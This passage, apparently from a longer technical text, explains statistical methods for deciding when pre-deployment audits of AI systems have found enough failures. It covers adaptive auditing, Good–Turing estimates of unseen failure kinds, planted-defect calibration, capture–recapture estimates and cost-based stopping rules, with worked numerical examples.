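Even after the budget is spent, a pass certifies the system only if the auditor would have found a failure mode had there been one. An auditor who tests the refund assistant only on greetings can soon declare a pass, even if the assistant mishandles refunds. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, if the auditor's method always converges on a failure mode when one exists. That guarantee applies in the limit and doesn't show how large a budget a particular system needs.

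In their first experiment, they simulated a model's performance on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They required 85% accuracy and made the simulated model worse at chemistry by varying amounts. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find it needed more cases, and the most successful method both adjusted its bets and allowed for a late start. Auditors who sampled evenly from known groups, or who relied on predictions made in advance, often passed models that had a failure mode. When the model had no failure mode, better auditors took longer to declare a pass because they kept finding its weakest areas.

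The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social needs, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven were below the required 83%. Each category's figure comes from only 81 notes, so about three categories would have fallen below 83% by chance even if the true rate were 88% in all of them, but chance can't explain a figure of 58%. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories' accuracy, but it learned from the text to sample the weak ones most often.

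### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

A team that repairs or plans for each failure it finds may care mainly about new kinds of failure. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next case will show a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 1,000 random conversations include 12 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the estimate is 1.2%. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where it also gives an upper bound on the chance that a test generator that has found no errors could still find one.

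Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use bets like those above to turn this into a stopping rule. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every case and stop once it is low enough. The method assumes this chance never rises, so a repair that introduces a new defect would invalidate it.

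They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than 10% of sessions would reveal a new kind of failure, which is a lot of work for a weak assurance. This is probably because most kinds were rare, so each discovery removed little of the remaining risk.

Li and colleagues also had a cheap judge grade every session and a trusted judge check a random sample. This reduced trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised sessions to 8,943. If we ignore the cheap judge's price, this method saves money only when a trusted label costs at least 2.7 times as much as running a session.

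### Planting known defects

A clean result is only as reliable as the auditor, so a team should test her on systems with known defects. If she finds 18 of 20 planted defects, her true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. If she finds all 20, it could still be as low as 86%. AuditBench warns that planted defects may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so it is safer to treat these figures as optimistic.

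The team also needs to know how often the auditor reports a defect in a sound system. Let *q*₁ be the chance that she reports a defect when there is one, and *q*₀ the chance that she reports one when there isn't. A clean audit multiplies the odds of a defect by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Suppose the odds are even and *q*₁ is 90%. If *q*₀ is 10%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a defect from 50% to 10%. If *q*₀ is 85%, the chance falls only to 40%, because she rarely clears even a sound system.

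Kaur observes that developers often build models with known flaws but almost never publish how many of those flaws their audits find. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive search as a separate trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. An independent repeat has to start over, for instance with a different person, and use nothing learned in the first search.

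The judges who score a planted-defect test can also make mistakes. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) planted defects in 47 design documents and used judge models to decide which defects each AI review had reported. For every document, the judges also received descriptions of six sham defects. Suppose the judges credit a reviewer with 80% of the real defects and 30% of the sham ones. If they wrongly credit missed defects at the same 30% rate, the reviewer found (0.80 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 71%, of the real defects. The paper notes that this kind of correction depends on the judges making the same mistakes with real defects as with sham ones.

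### Estimating what remains from two searches

*Capture–recapture*, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many defects two independent searches have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure in the refund assistant and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it probably finds about half of everything. Its 15 would then be half of 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. In general, the estimated total is

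*n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the overlap.

The estimate assumes that a defect found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 40 defects, and each team finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. Each team finds 20 defects, with about 16.4 in common. The formula gives a total of 24.4, and the teams have found 23.6 between them, so they would conclude that about one defect remains when there are really 16. Teams that deliberately divide the work overestimate how many defects remain, because they find fewer in common than the formula assumes.

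If the two reviewers found no defects in common, the formula divides by zero. A common correction, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, avoids this but can still mislead. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects. The estimated total is 12, which would mean that none remain, but the only evidence for this is that one reviewer found nothing.

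More searchers improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four searchers. With several searches, a team can estimate the number of unseen defects as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of defects found exactly once and *f*₂ the number found exactly twice. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six rounds of testing found 12 bugs, seven of them once and two twice. The formula suggests about 12 more remain, or about 24 in total, and the study's own method also predicts 24.

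*Crowdtesting* (2018) stops testing when the estimated total number of defects equals the number already found. This rule tends to stop too early because easy defects make the estimate too low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) adds that such estimates cover only defects that the same kind of search could still find. For example, two teams that test in English can't estimate how many defects appear only in Spanish. Testers therefore have good reason to continue when the estimate is large, but only weak evidence that they are finished when it is small.

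### Stopping when the next test costs too much

An auditor can always run one more case, so she has to compare its cost with the harm it might prevent. Suppose a defect is present with probability *π* and, if present, shows on a fraction *f* of random cases. Finding it before release would avert harm worth *H*, net of the cost of repair. The next case then averts *πfH* on average, and she should stop when this is less than the cost of the case, *c*. Every clean case lowers *π*, so later cases would be worth even less.

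For example, suppose *π* starts at 20% and each case costs $5, including the judge's time and any delay to the release.

| Share of cases on which the defect shows | Harm averted by finding it | Clean cases before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 389 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | About 39,000 |

With the figures in the top row, the auditor stops when the chance of a defect is still about 0.5%, which leaves an expected harm of $500. Stopping is still right because another $5 case has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding the defect. In the middle row, even the first random case is worth only $2. Raising the prior from 20% to 40% adds only 98 cases to the top row, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the prior.

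A better test changes the answer more than a larger budget does. If an adaptive search suggests a kind of question on which the defect would show half the time, 12 clean cases at the same price would reduce the defect's probability to below 0.01%. This holds only if the search has found the right kind of question, so the auditor may also want to keep some random cases.

Kaur decides when the evidence is good enough for release by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall to 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, this takes 915 clean cases if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%. If an acceptable model never fails, it takes 459. The calculation leaves out the price of each case, so a team may not be able to afford the evidence it needs.

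This is most likely when a failure is extremely rare and extremely harmful. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. The company can still reduce *H* directly, for instance by requiring a person to approve every refund above a certain amount.
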